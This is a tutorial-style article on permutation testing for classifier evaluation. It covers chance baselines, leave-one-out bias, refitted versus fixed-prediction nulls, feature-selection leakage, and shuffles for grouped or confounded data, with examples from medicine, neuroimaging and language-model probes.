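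Bestgen found that the gap between the prevalence and the true chance level is below 0.01 once there are at least 600 documents, and advises researchers with collections of that size to call the prevalence an excellent approximation. But he measured the absolute gap. A collection of 1,000 cases with five positives is well above his 600-document minimum, yet its prevalence is less than half of the true chance level.

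A constant prediction still scores exactly the prevalence, which can be slightly lower than the average score from ranking the cases at random.

| Positives in 1,000 cases | Standard deviation of AUROC | AUROC that 5% of random rankings reach | Prevalence | Mean average precision | Standard deviation of average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.61 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
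| 100 | 0.030 | 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.011 |

The last column comes from the variance formula of Manzhos and colleagues, with the cut-off set to the full length of the list. The formula, which is too long to copy here, gives the right variance for Bestgen's ten rankings.

The table has no 5% threshold for average precision because the mean and standard deviation aren't enough to find one when the distribution has a long upper tail. In the running example, the 2% of random rankings that put a positive first all score at least 0.06, even if the other 19 positives are at the bottom. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put fewer than 0.2% of rankings that high, so a team that relied on it would report a p-value more than ten times too small for a score of 0.06.

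Lopes and Bontempi (2014), in *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve*, derived the mean and variance of the chance AUPRC, with separate means for different ways of joining the points of the curve. They proposed approximating the distribution with a beta curve, which is an improvement because it can be lopsided. But a beta curve with the mean and variance in the table still puts only about 1% of rankings above 0.06. With so few positives, shuffling the labels is safer than relying on either curve.

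If the team's score is the number of positives among the top 50, the team can calculate its chance distribution exactly. Under a random ranking, the count follows the hypergeometric distribution for drawing 50 cases without replacement from 1,000, of which 20 are positive. A random ranking puts three or more positives in the top 50 about 7% of the time and four or more about 1.5% of the time, so four is the smallest count that is significant at the 0.05 level.

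### The best score without looking at the inputs

For scores based on yes-or-no predictions, "chance" can mean several things, because the expected score from guessing can depend on how many cases the classifier flags. *The Dutch Draw* (Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) defines a baseline using classifiers that ignore the cases' features and flag a random subset. The Dutch Draw baseline is the best expected score such a classifier can get with any subset size.

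Most of the baselines are simple formulas. In the running example, the baseline accuracy is 0.98, from flagging nobody. Precision is 0.02 whatever the size of the subset, and balanced accuracy is 0.5. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is highest when everybody is flagged, at 2P/(P + n) = 40/1,020, or about 0.039. Flagging everybody also gives a baseline recall of 1, which no model can beat, so recall is uninformative by itself.

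*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other method that ignores the features has a better expected score, as long as the score doesn't depend on the order of the cases and the test set is in random order. Without the random order, the claim would be false, because a fixed list of answers might match the labels perfectly.

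Van de Bijl and colleagues call it a major warning sign when a model scores below this baseline. In their heart disease prediction example, the baseline F1 was 0.735. A decision tree got 0.727 and a nearest-neighbour model 0.710, and they concluded that the tree should not be used.

That may be good advice about using the tree, but it doesn't mean that the tree learned nothing. Its reported results correspond to flagging 15 of 31 test patients, 12 of them correctly, when 18 of the 31 had the disease. If the team shuffled those 31 labels and kept the predictions, F1 would average about 0.53, and only 2% of shuffles would reach the tree's 0.727. The tree therefore passes a shuffled-label test at the 0.05 level but fails the Dutch Draw test on the same predictions. The permutation null shows the F1 scores that a classifier flagging 15 patients would get by chance, while the Dutch Draw baseline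 comes from flagging all 31, which gives a high F1 when most patients are ill.

Accuracy has the reverse problem when positives are rare. Van de Bijl and colleagues tested six well-known image classifiers on 1,000 object categories, treating each category as a separate yes-or-no task. Flagging nothing gives an accuracy of 0.999 in every category, and each classifier scored below that in between 43 and 112 categories. A classifier beats this baseline only if more than half of the cases it flags are positive. Random flags would be right one time in 1,000, so a classifier whose flags are right 40% of the time still falls below the baseline, even though it is right 400 times as often as random flagging.

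### Binomial thresholds for accuracy

When the two classes are equally common, a chance prediction on an independent held-out case is like a coin flip, so the number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution. For its accuracy to be significant at 0.05, a classifier needs at least 15 correct out of 20 (75%), 26 out of 40 (65%), 59 out of 100 (59%) or 527 out of 1,000 (52.7%).

The same reasoning works for more classes. In the silent-digit study described earlier, 99% of the 100,000 shuffles had an accuracy of 12.2% or lower. A binomial distribution with 1,000 cases and a one-in-ten chance of being correct on each gives the same threshold to within 0.1 percentage points, so the shuffles weren't needed to find it.

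Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, warned researchers who decode brain signals not to compare accuracy with the theoretical 50% when they have few samples. They provided a table of the accuracy needed to beat chance at each sample size. According to *Machine Learning*, a Discover news article about the study, small samples produced high accuracies by luck with all three kinds of classifier they tried and with every type of cross-validation.

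The thresholds are less reliable under cross-validation because the predictions are not independent. Each case is used to test one model and to train the others, and those models share most of their training data. In *On the Statistical Assessment of Small Sample Classification*, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2013) classified random data with cross-validation and found that the accuracies didn't follow the binomial distribution. The group covers the same problem at greater length in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies* (2014).

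The binomial test can understate or overstate significance. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes a test on 1,000 simulated brain-scan datasets that contained no signal. Each dataset had 15 blocks of scans per condition, and the binomial test treated them as 15 coin flips. At the 0.05 level it should have produced about 50 false positives, but it produced none. The researchers then tested every block ten times, each time with a different partner from the other condition, and counted all the repetitions as separate flips. The average accuracy was still 50%, but the binomial test now greatly overstated significance, because retesting the same blocks gives a steadier estimate but doesn't add independent flips.

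Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) recommend a binomial test when cross-validation isn't used and a permutation test when it is.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation can push chance below 0.5

Cross-validation can also move the centre of the chance distribution. The clearest example is leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single case. It is popular with small datasets because every model trains on all the cases but one. One case isn't enough to compute an AUROC, so researchers pool the predictions from all the folds and compute a single AUROC.

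Suppose a dataset has 50 cases, 10 of them positive, and each is held out in turn. When the held-out case is positive, nine of the other 49 are positive, or 18.4%. When it is negative, 10 of the other 49 are positive, or 20.4%. A model that ignores the features and predicts the share of positives in its training data therefore gives every positive case a score of 0.184 and every negative case 0.204. All the negatives rank above all the positives, so the AUROC is 0.

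*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) proves that this happens in any dataset and measures how much it affects real training methods. On random features and labels, a fair evaluation would give a mean AUROC of 0.5, but logistic regression averaged 0.23, and random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. Logistic regression is affected more because its predictions stay closer to the average training label, especially under strong regularization, a penalty that keeps the model simple. Its AUROC was 0 with the strongest regularization tested and averaged 0.48 with the weakest.

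On random data, reversing a model's predictions can turn an AUROC of 0.23 into 0.77. A tester who does this, thinking the model has learned the pattern backwards, could make a model that has learned nothing look good. Austin and colleagues make the same point with a deliberately useless model that predicts the negative of the average training label and gets a perfect AUROC of 1 on any dataset.

The bias also affects models that have learned something, but less strongly. On 49 public datasets cut down to 50 cases each, removing the bias raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Models that were already close to perfect barely changed. In four analyses based on published medical studies, the gains were 0.005 to 0.021. More worryingly, leave-one-out can lead researchers to choose the wrong model, since it penalizes strong regularization even where that would work best.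 *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a review of cross-validation in brain imaging, also found leave-one-out estimates unstable and biased.

Austin and colleagues propose dropping one more training case in each fold, picked at random from the opposite class to the held-out case. Every training set then has the same share of positives, and in their simulations the chance AUROC returned to 0.5. Larger folds also remove the bias if each has exactly the same mix of classes. When the researchers left out five cases at a time, the bias vanished at a prevalence of 20%, where each fold can hold exactly one positive, but not at 10%. If the team in the running example cross-validated on its 1,000 cases, it could avoid the bias by using ten folds with two positives and 98 negatives each.

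### When a formula is enough

The AUROC formula is enough for a trained model that the team tests once on independent held-out cases, provided that few case scores are tied. Ties make the chance distribution narrower, and if the model gives every case the same score, every shuffle gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The binomial and hypergeometric distributions are also enough for the simple counts they describe. All of these are useful before any data arrive, too. For example, the table gives a threshold of 0.71 for five positives, so a team that expects an AUROC of about 0.65 would probably miss significance with that few.

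Average precision needs shuffles for its p-value, but not for its mean under chance. Shuffles are also needed for scores without a known formula and for any score computed by cross-validation, where the model usually has to be retrained on each set of shuffled labels. When cases come in groups, the chance distribution can be much wider than any of these formulas predict, and only a shuffle that preserves the group structure will show this.

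Even when shuffles are necessary, the team can use the formulas to catch programming errors. With fixed predictions and few ties, the shuffled AUROCs in the running example should average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.065, and the shuffled average precisions should average 0.026. After 1,000 shuffles, an average AUROC of 0.52 would be about ten standard errors too high, and the team should look for a bug before interpreting the p-value.

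## Building the null: what to shuffle and what to run again

Recomputing the score "in exactly the same way" for each shuffle can mean two things. The team can keep its trained model and compare the existing predictions with the shuffled labels, which takes seconds and produces a fixed-prediction null. Or it can train a new model on each set of shuffled labels, which can take weeks and produces a refitted null. The faster method is sometimes badly wrong, though in some cases it is exactly as good as the slower one.

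### The two procedures

For a fixed-prediction null, the team trains once and shuffles only the held-out labels:

```
model       = train(training features, training labels)
case_scores = model applied to the held-out features
observed    = score(case_scores, held-out labels)

repeat B times:
    shuffled = random reordering of the held-out labels
    save score(case_scores, shuffled)
```

For a refitted null, the whole analysis becomes one function. The team calls it once with the true labels and B times with shuffled ones:

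```
analyse(features, labels):
    divide the cases into training and held-out cases
    select features, resample, tune and train on the training cases
    return score(case scores of held-out cases, held-out labels)

observed = analyse(features, true labels)

repeat B times:
    shuffled = random reordering of all the labels
    save analyse(features, shuffled)
```

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, explain that the fixed-prediction null tests whether this particular classifier does better than chance, while the refitted null tests whether any classifier can be learned that does. They prefer the second because the null hypothesis is about the data and not about one model, so the whole procedure should be rerun on each shuffle. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) similarly distinguishes the accuracy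 of one trained predictor from the average accuracy of the algorithm that produced it. A significant result for either is evidence that the classes differ.

The refitted null applies only to the procedure inside the function, so "any classifier" is a little too broad. If that procedure fits a linear model and p = 0.4, a non-linear model might still find a relationship between the features and the labels.

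Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) proved in the later journal version, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, that both methods keep the false-alarm rate at or below α when the data are split into training and test sets. For both methods, the probability of detecting a signal also approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that the classifier's true accuracy stays above chance. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how much computation each requires, as long as the held-out labels played no part in building the model.

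### When retraining changes the result

In the running example, retraining would add nothing if the held-out labels were not used to build the model, no case scores are tied, and every shuffle leaves 20 positives among the 1,000 held-out cases. Each shuffle then puts the 20 positives in random places in the ranking, whichever model produced it. AUROC therefore has exactly the same distribution with or without retraining, and so does average precision.

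Scores that need a cut-off can behave differently, because a model trained on shuffled labels may flag far fewer cases than one trained on the real labels. Kim and colleagues also point out that accuracies computed from fixed predictions can take fewer distinct values, which may make the significance threshold stricter than necessary. They think the refitted null may therefore be more powerful. The 2016 version describes the expected differences as minor.

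Cross-validation can make the fixed-prediction null completely wrong. Austin and colleagues describe a deliberately useless model that gets an AUROC of 1 on any dataset under leave-one-out cross-validation. With 50 cases, 10 of them positive, only one of about 10 billion possible labelings matches its predictions perfectly. A tester who kept the predictions and shuffled the labels would almost never see another AUROC of 1, so the useless model would get the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allows. Rerunning the cross-validation on each shuffle would give an AUROC of 1 every time, and therefore a p-value of 1.

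The two methods disagree because every cross-validated prediction depends on the labels of the other cases. Keeping the predictions while shuffling the labels removes that dependence from the null but not from the observed score. For each repetition, the tester should shuffle once, before making the folds, and use the same shuffled labels throughout. If the folds are balanced by label, the tester has to rebuild them after each shuffle. Otherwise, ten folds that had two positives each can end up with uneven numbers, such as none, one or five, which can bring back the bias that balancing was supposed to remove.

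### Shuffling only the training labels

A third method is to shuffle the training labels, retrain, and test on the true held-out labels. *MVPANI*, a toolkit for analysing brain images, computes its p-values this way. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of what can be decoded from the internal states of language models, refitted a classifier on 1,000 sets of relabelled development cases and tested each refitted classifier on an unchanged benchmark.

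Shuffling only the training labels doesn't produce extra false alarms when the training and test cases are separate, but it can miss an obvious signal. Suppose a single feature separates the classes perfectly and the model is linear. A model trained on shuffled labels will learn by chance either that high values mean positive or that low values do, so its AUROC on the true test labels is either 1 or 0. About half of the shuffled scores tie with the perfect observed score, and p is about 0.5. The problem is usually less extreme with hundreds of features, but shuffling the test labels as well avoids it with almost no extra computation.

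### Every step that saw the labels goes inside the loop

A refitted null is only correct if each shuffle repeats every step that used the labels. The obvious one is training, but there are usually several others:

- Feature selection, if it ranks features by how well they predict the label.
- Tuning, including the choice of model type or of which layer to probe.
- Resampling, such as duplicating the positives so that the classes are more equal. The team has to shuffle first and then duplicate whichever cases are now positive.
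- Early stopping, which ends training when the score on a validation set stops improving. A shuffled run has to choose its own stopping point from its own shuffled validation labels.
- Setting a cut-off, if the score needs one.

Steps that never use the labels can stay outside the shuffling loop. *Same Evidence, Different Target* kept the feature scaling fixed in its main tests, because standardizing a feature needs only its mean and spread. In another test it chose the regularization strength from the development data, so it repeated that choice in all 1,000 shuffles. Computing embeddings with a pretrained model can also stay outside the loop, as long as the model wasn't trained on these labels.

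*Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* is a good example of repeating the tuning in every shuffle. The researchers tried ten settings for how many brain connections to keep, from the best 10% to all of them. In each of 10,000 shuffles, they tried all ten again and recorded only the highest accuracy. They therefore compared the best accuracy on the real labels with shuffled-label accuracies that were also the best of ten.

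The same rule applies to ordinary cross-validation. According to course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, all elements of model selection belong within the cross-validation loop.

### The textbook example: 50 cases and 5,000 noise features

The standard warning about breaking this rule comes from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, and lecturers still repeat it. Slides from the University of Michigan use an example with 50 cases and 5,000 features. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* notes use one with 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements. In the Stanford example, the analyst uses all the data to select the 20 genes most strongly associated with cancer, then cross-validates a classifier on those 20.

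Suppose all 5,000 features in the 50-case version are pure noise. By chance, about 100 of them will have a correlation with the labels of 0.33 or stronger, positive or negative. If the analyst keeps those 100, cross-validation will make a classifier look very good, even though it can do no better than a coin flip on new cases. This happens because the analyst used the held-out cases to help choose the features.

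A simplified version makes it possible to calculate both nulls. Let each feature be a coin flip, 0 or 1, for each of the 50 cases, 25 of which are positive. The analyst keeps the one feature that agrees with the labels most often and predicts "positive" wherever it is 1. A given coin-flip feature agrees with 38 or more of the 50 labels with probability 0.00015. That sounds negligible, but with 5,000 features the probability that at least one of them does it is

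1 − (1 − 0.00015)<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.53

Say the best feature agrees with 38 labels. Cross-validating the one-feature classifier gives an accuracy of 38/50 = 76%, since the rule is the same in every fold. The p-value depends on where the selection happens:

| What each shuffle repeats | Labels matched in a typical shuffle | p for 38 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cross-validation, with the selected feature kept | About 25 of 50 | About 0.0003 |
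| The selection as well, from all 5,000 features | 37 to 39 of 50 | About 0.53 |

With selection outside the loop, the null contains the scores of one arbitrary feature, while the observed score comes from the best of 5,000. Repeating the selection inside the loop means that each null score also comes from the best of 5,000. That best feature matches between 37 and 39 labels in about 85% of shuffles, so an observed count of 38 is ordinary.

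The second p-value is correct even though the analysis is flawed, because the shuffled analyses have the same flaw. But the 76% accuracy is still meaningless as a forecast of performance on new data, and the test now has little power to detect real features. A real feature that matched 35 of the 50 labels would be convincing by itself, since a match that good would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. Here, though, noise features that matched more labels would be selected instead. The remedy is to select features separately within each training fold. Both the accuracy of a model built on noise and the null accuracies then return to about 50%.

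Researchers are under pressure to combine feature selection and resampling incorrectly. *A Case Study* illustrates the danger with a researcher who had 75 samples from each of two classes and roughly 10,000 predictors, and who hoped for an accuracy of at least 80%. Cross-validation with methods that select features as part of the fitting gave just under 60%.

Shuffled runs can't repeat a decision that a person made by eye, such as dropping features after looking at plots of all the labelled data. The only clean solution is a held-out set that nobody has looked at.

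### Why training scores don't work

Skipping the held-out set and scoring a flexible model on its training cases, as a team with few positives may be tempted to do, makes the test worthless. The simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of the most similar training case. Each training case is most similar to itself, so accuracy on the training data is 100% whether the labels are true or shuffled. A linear model can usually reach 100% on any labels too when there are more features than cases, and large neural networks can memorise random labels.

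The two nulls then fail in opposite ways. In a refitted null, every shuffled score is perfect, so p = 1 no matter how strong the signal is. In a fixed-prediction null, the observed score is perfect but the shuffled scores are near chance, so p is tiny even if the labels are random.

Two years after the brain-scan study by Golland and Fischl, Golland and other colleagues analysed the permutation test mathematically. They found that its behaviour depends on the Rademacher average, which measures this ability to memorise by how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. The same quantity controls how far a classifier's training error can be from its error on new cases.

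Training scores work better for simple models. Kim and colleagues compared training accuracy with held-out accuracy for two simple linear classifiers, using refitted nulls for both. Held-out accuracy was slightly more powerful with 200 cases per class and 200 features, but training accuracy tended to do better in other simulations with fewer features or fewer cases. Training accuracy can work for such models because they are too rigid to fit every labeling and because no cases have to be held out. A training score is still a poor estimate of performance, though. *Prediction error estimation* found it seriously biased in small studies that select features from thousands of candidates.

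### The cost of refitting and a shortcut for linear models

If one training run takes an hour, 1,000 shuffles take almost six weeks on one machine, and ten-fold cross-validation multiplies that by ten. *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) used 1,000 shuffles for an error estimate that needed a single training run. To reduce the number of training runs for ten-fold cross-validation, it used only 100 shuffles and counted each fold's result separately, which also gave 1,000 values. But ten folds from one shuffle aren't equivalent to ten shuffles, because they share the same labels. Results from single folds also vary more than averages over ten folds, so they shouldn't serve as the null for an average.

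A much better saving is possible for some linear models. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses it for probes that look for benchmark contamination, which happens when a language model's training data included the test questions. The probe tries to tell suspect items from reference items using the model's internal activations. It is a ridge regression, meaning a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If X holds the training features, y the training labels and λ the strength of the penalty, the prediction for a held-out case with features x is

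prediction = xᵀ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ y

where I is the identity matrix. Everything to the left of y depends only on the features and the folds. The tester can therefore compute it once for all cases and store it as a matrix. Multiplying that matrix by a shuffled list of labels gives exactly the predictions of a probe retrained on those labels.

With 1,000 items in each set and 2,048 features, Braun needed 6.5 seconds to build the matrix and 1.2 milliseconds for each shuffle, so 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds. Refitting the model for each shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours in total. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its predictions aren't linear in the labels.

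The shortcut is exact only if λ stays the same. If the team tunes λ on the labels, it can build one matrix for each candidate value and choose λ again in every shuffle, which still takes little compute. For larger models, the team may be able to freeze a pretrained network and refit only a small classifier on top of it. If it has to train the whole network on the labels, a separate held-out set with a fixed-prediction null is usually the only practical option.

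Braun also compared the refitted null with an alternative that kept the fitted probe and resampled the items. In simulations with no contamination and a significance level of 0.05, the refitted null gave false alarms 2.0% to 2.5% of the time, and the alternative gave them 3.0% to 8.7% of the time. The alternative's rate was higher because it ignored the variation from fitting the probe. This is weaker evidence against fixed predictions than it looks, because the alternative was a bootstrap, which draws items with replacement, and not a label shuffle. Each rate is also uncertain by about three percentage points, given the 40 to 60 simulations per setting that Braun describes.

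### When a correction is itself an estimate

Braun's tests on real models show that repeating the steps that used the labels isn't always enough. Braun trained a probe at every layer of the language model and looked for a pattern in how accuracy changed with depth. Ordinary differences in wording can also produce such a pattern, so Braun estimated their effect by dividing the reference items into two unlike halves and measuring the pattern there. The final score was the observed pattern minus this estimate.

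In one set of tests, Braun used a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with a random part of a benchmark, repeated either seven or 50 times. The four tests covered both levels of repetition, with shorter and longer extracts of each item. One gave p = 0.0075, which would normally count as a clear detection.

There were already reasons to doubt the significant result. It was for seven repetitions, while 50 repetitions should have left a stronger trace. With the shorter extract, the same seven repetitions gave a score of the opposite sign. And the result was significant only after the correction.

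The problem was that the correction depended on a random division of the reference items, but the permutation null treated it as an exact number. When Braun recomputed it with eight different divisions per test, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null. Adding random errors of that size to the shuffled scores raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun withdrew the detection and concluded that none of the tests showed contamination.

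The second p-value isn't exact either. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the shuffled scores, and it estimates the size of those errors from only eight divisions. But the first p-value was clearly too small. A team that subtracts an estimated baseline from its score should recompute the baseline several times with different random choices. If the baseline varies as much as the shuffled scores do, the ordinary p-value is not trustworthy.

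### Shuffling features within classes

The methods so far break the connection between features and labels. The second test by Ojala and Garriga leaves the labels alone and shuffles each feature separately among the cases of the same class. Each feature keeps its relationship to the label but loses its relationships with the other features within each class. The tester retrains the classifier on each shuffled dataset and computes the p-value as usual.

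Ojala and Garriga demonstrated the difference with two datasets of 16 cases each. The classifier made no errors on either, and shuffling the labels gave p = 0.001 for both. When they shuffled the features within each class, p was 0.358 for one dataset and still 0.001 for the other. The classifier had found a real connection between features and labels in both datasets, but it depended on how the features combined only in the one where p stayed at 0.001.

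Two invented datasets show how this can happen. In the first, one feature is 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. Shuffling it within a class changes nothing, because all the values are the same. The classifier makes no errors on any shuffled dataset, and p = 1. The second dataset has two features, and a case is positive when exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature is useful alone, since each is 1 for half of the positives and half of the negatives. Shuffling within classes breaks up the pairs of values, and the classifier drops to chance level.

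A high p-value in this test therefore suggests that a simpler model, one that adds up the evidence from each feature separately, might do just as well. It doesn't mean the classifier has failed. A low p-value suggests that the classifier is using combinations of features and that the simpler model would do worse.

The second test is also useful because the first is easy to pass. The scikit-learn documentation cites Ojala and Garriga for the warning that shuffling labels can give a low p-value even if the data have only weak structure. This is partly due to sample size. If the running example had 100 times as many cases, with 2,000 positives among 100,000, the AUROC needed for significance at 0.05 would fall from about 0.61 to 0.511, although hardly anyone would have a use for a model that weak.

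In both tests, the shuffle has to respect any groups among the cases.

### When only some of the positives are labelled

Private datasets often have a few confirmed positives and many examples that nobody has checked. A company may have 20 confirmed incidents among 1,000 reports, while the other 980 include an unknown number of missed incidents. Without confirmed negatives, the team can't compute an ordinary accuracy or AUROC.

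Xu and Ackerman (2024), in *Leveraging permutation testing to assess confidence in positive-unlabeled learning*, suggest a way to run a shuffled-label test when the only labels are known positives. They hide a fifth of the known positives among the unlabelled cases as "spies", then train a classifier to separate the rest from a random sample of unlabelled cases, which are treated as negatives. They repeat this with 100 samples and average the predictions for the cases left out of each sample. The score is either the share of spies classified as positive or the spies' average prediction. After every known positive has been a spy, they shuffle the "known positive" labels among all the cases and repeat the whole procedure.

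On artificial data with 200 cases and 200 features, the test gave p below 0.05 in fewer than 1% of 1,000 repetitions when the true classes were identical. It detected the difference when the classes were well separated and half of the cases were truly negative. It also succeeded on three real biomedical datasets, even with only 10 to 25 known positives.

The test failed when only 10% of the cases were truly negative. For the best-separated classes, the classifier still ranked the unlabelled cases with an AUROC of 0.88, but the p-value wasn't significant. The shuffle probably explains much of this. If 90% of all cases are positive, a random selection of supposed positives is also about 90% positive, so the shuffled labels are nearly as good as the real ones.

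A team looking for something rare is in the opposite situation, which should be easier. If 50 of the 1,000 reports are really incidents, a random selection of 20 will contain one on average, so the shuffled labels carry almost no information. Xu and Ackerman didn't test data that lopsided, though. The highest share of true negatives in their data was 50%.

The larger danger for such a team is how the known positives were found. The shuffle tests whether labelled cases differ from unlabelled ones, not whether positives differ from negatives. Xu and Ackerman mention protein interactions, where the known examples may be those easiest to crystallize. Similarly, a company's confirmed incidents may all come from one department that files long reports. The classifier could recognize that department's style, find every spy and get a tiny p-value without learning anything about incidents. Checking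 a random sample of the unlabelled reports by hand would give the team some real negatives and perhaps a few missed positives.

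## Shuffling when cases are grouped, ordered in time or confounded

Suppose 12 of the 20 positives in the running example are records of one patient, and every other case comes from a different patient. The classifier will probably give the 12 records similar case scores because they describe the same person. If it has learned nothing about the disease, the 12 will be grouped together at a random place in the ranking, which could be near the top.

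A plain shuffle, in which any label can move to any case, hardly ever produces such a cluster. It scatters the 20 positive labels over the ranking, where high and low places mostly cancel out. That is why the chance AUROC in the running example has a standard deviation of only 0.065. If the twelve records have the same case score, the AUROC is really an average of nine independent places in the ranking, one with a weight of 12/20 and eight with a weight of 1/20. Each place has a variance of 1/12, so

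variance of AUROC ≈ (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²) / 12 = 0.032

The standard deviation is 0.178, almost three times as large. With a plain shuffle, any AUROC above 0.61 would still count as significant at the 0.05 level, and a useless classifier would exceed that threshold about 32% of the time.

The patient's twelve labels depend on one another, so they aren't exchangeable with other patients' labels. The simplest solution is to merge each patient's records into one case, for example by averaging the case scores. The team then has nine positives, the standard deviation of a chance AUROC is 0.097, and the threshold rises to 0.66. If merging would lose too much information, or if one patient can have both labels, the team has to restrict the shuffle instead.

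### Four restricted shuffles

| Shuffle | What moves | What the tester must assume if the null hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups | All cases in a group get the same new label | Any group could have had any other group's label |
| Within groups | Labels change places only inside each group | Cases in the same group could have had each other's labels |
| Within levels of a confounder | Labels change places only among cases with a similar value of the confounder | Cases with similar values could have had each other's labels |
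| Circular shift | The whole sequence of labels slides along in time, and its end wraps round to the start | The series behaves in the same way throughout |

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes shuffling whole groups (whole-block exchangeability) and shuffling within groups (within-block exchangeability). Shuffling whole groups suits data in which every case in a group has the same label, such as many scans of one patient, all labelled with that patient's diagnosis. Shuffling within groups suits data in which each group contains both labels. Groups with only one label add nothing to a within-group test, because swapping identical labels changes nothing.

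Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, shuffle within groups to check software that estimates the unknown parameters behind a dataset. For each simulated dataset, the true parameter value and several values drawn by the software form one group of examples. A classifier tries to tell the true values from the drawn ones, which should be impossible if the software is accurate. Yao and Domke keep each group entirely within either the training set or the validation set. They then create a fixed-prediction null by shuffling the labels inside each validation group and rescoring the existing predictions.

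A confounder is something related to both the features and the label, such as the department a record comes from. Suppose an emergency department supplied half of the 1,000 cases in the running example, including 18 of the 20 positives. A classifier that recognizes only the department has an AUROC of about 0.70, and a plain shuffle gives p ≈ 0.0002. Shuffling labels only within each department leaves 18 positives in the emergency department every time, so every shuffled score equals the observed score and p = 1.

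Confounders such as age are harder to handle, because the team has to divide them into bands. In a wide band, the positives may still be older than the negatives. A very narrow band may contain only one class, so shuffling its labels changes nothing.

Groups can also be nested, such as records within patients within hospitals. According to *Multi-level block permutation*, a shuffle that preserves the grouping at every level controls false positives even when cases depend strongly on each other. Allowing fewer arrangements reduces power somewhat, though the loss should be small in large datasets.

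### Classifiers that recognize the participant

Grouped cases cause a different problem when the same person appears in both the training and test data. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), using smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. A record-wise split assigns each recording to training or testing at random, so participants usually have recordings in both. A participant-wise split puts all of a person's recordings in the same set.

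With a record-wise split, a classifier can learn to recognize each person's voice and recall the diagnosis that goes with it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues call this identity confounding. Their test for whether a classifier has learned anything about the disease as well has five steps:

1. Split the recordings into a training set and a test set, and keep this split throughout.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between participants, giving all of a participant's recordings the same new diagnosis.
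3. Train a new classifier on the training recordings with their shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score it on the test recordings, again with the shuffled diagnoses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and compute the p-value as usual.

Under a record-wise split, each person has the same made-up diagnosis in training and testing, so a classifier that can recognize people can still predict it. This moves the null above 0.5, and the size of the shift shows how much of the score recognition alone can explain. Under a participant-wise split, recognizing people doesn't help, and the null stays centred on 0.5.

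The main voice dataset had 11 men with Parkinson's and 11 without, with at least 100 recordings each. The groups were matched for age because the shuffle can't distinguish a classifier that detects the disease from one that detects old age. A random forest trained on 13 voice features had an AUROC of 0.952 with a record-wise split. The median AUROC for shuffled diagnoses was 0.954 (p = 0.58), so the classifier predicted shuffled diagnoses just as well as real ones.

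A plain shuffle of the recordings would have missed this. With about 550 test recordings from each class, the AUROC under a plain shuffle is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.017, so 0.952 is more than 25 standard deviations above chance. As Chaibub Neto and colleagues explain, a plain shuffle can't distinguish between a classifier recognizing the disease and one recognizing the participants. Shuffling by participant but keeping the original predictions would also have failed, because that null is centred on 0.5 too. The test works only if the classifier is retrained on the shuffled labels, so that it can learn which made-up diagnosis each participant has.

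They also devised a separate test for identity confounding itself. It compares the median of the participant-shuffled scores with the medians obtained after shuffling the features between recordings, which makes people unrecognizable. With 1,000 feature shuffles and 300 label shuffles for each, this requires 300,000 training runs. However, a raised null doesn't rule out a real disease signal. In a simulation where the only difference between people was a real effect of the disease, the record-wise null still had a median of 0.55, because the effect makes people easier to tell apart.

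M. A. Little objected to participant-wise splits in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. When a study has few participants and they differ a lot, those in the training set may not resemble those in the test set, so the classifier learns too little and its score is too pessimistic. A gap between the record-wise and participant-wise scores would then not prove that the record-wise score was inflated.

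The voice results are strong evidence that underfitting isn't the whole explanation, since made-up diagnoses gave the same high score. But results from a finger-tapping task suggest that Little was partly right about underfitting. In that task the classifier detected the disease, with p = 0.014 for the record-wise split and p = 0.055 for the participant-wise one. With 290 participants instead of 22, the participant-wise p-values were much lower. For voice, the p-value stayed above 0.05 in all 30 random splits, even with 240 participants.

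The published version, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), adds two public voice datasets, with 32 and 40 people, whose null distributions were also far above 0.5. The paper cites a review in which 28 of 62 papers with repeated measurements had used record-wise splits, and it recommends against them. The participant shuffle can give a correct p-value under either split, but an AUROC of 0.952 from a record-wise split can't be used to estimate how well the model will perform on new patients.

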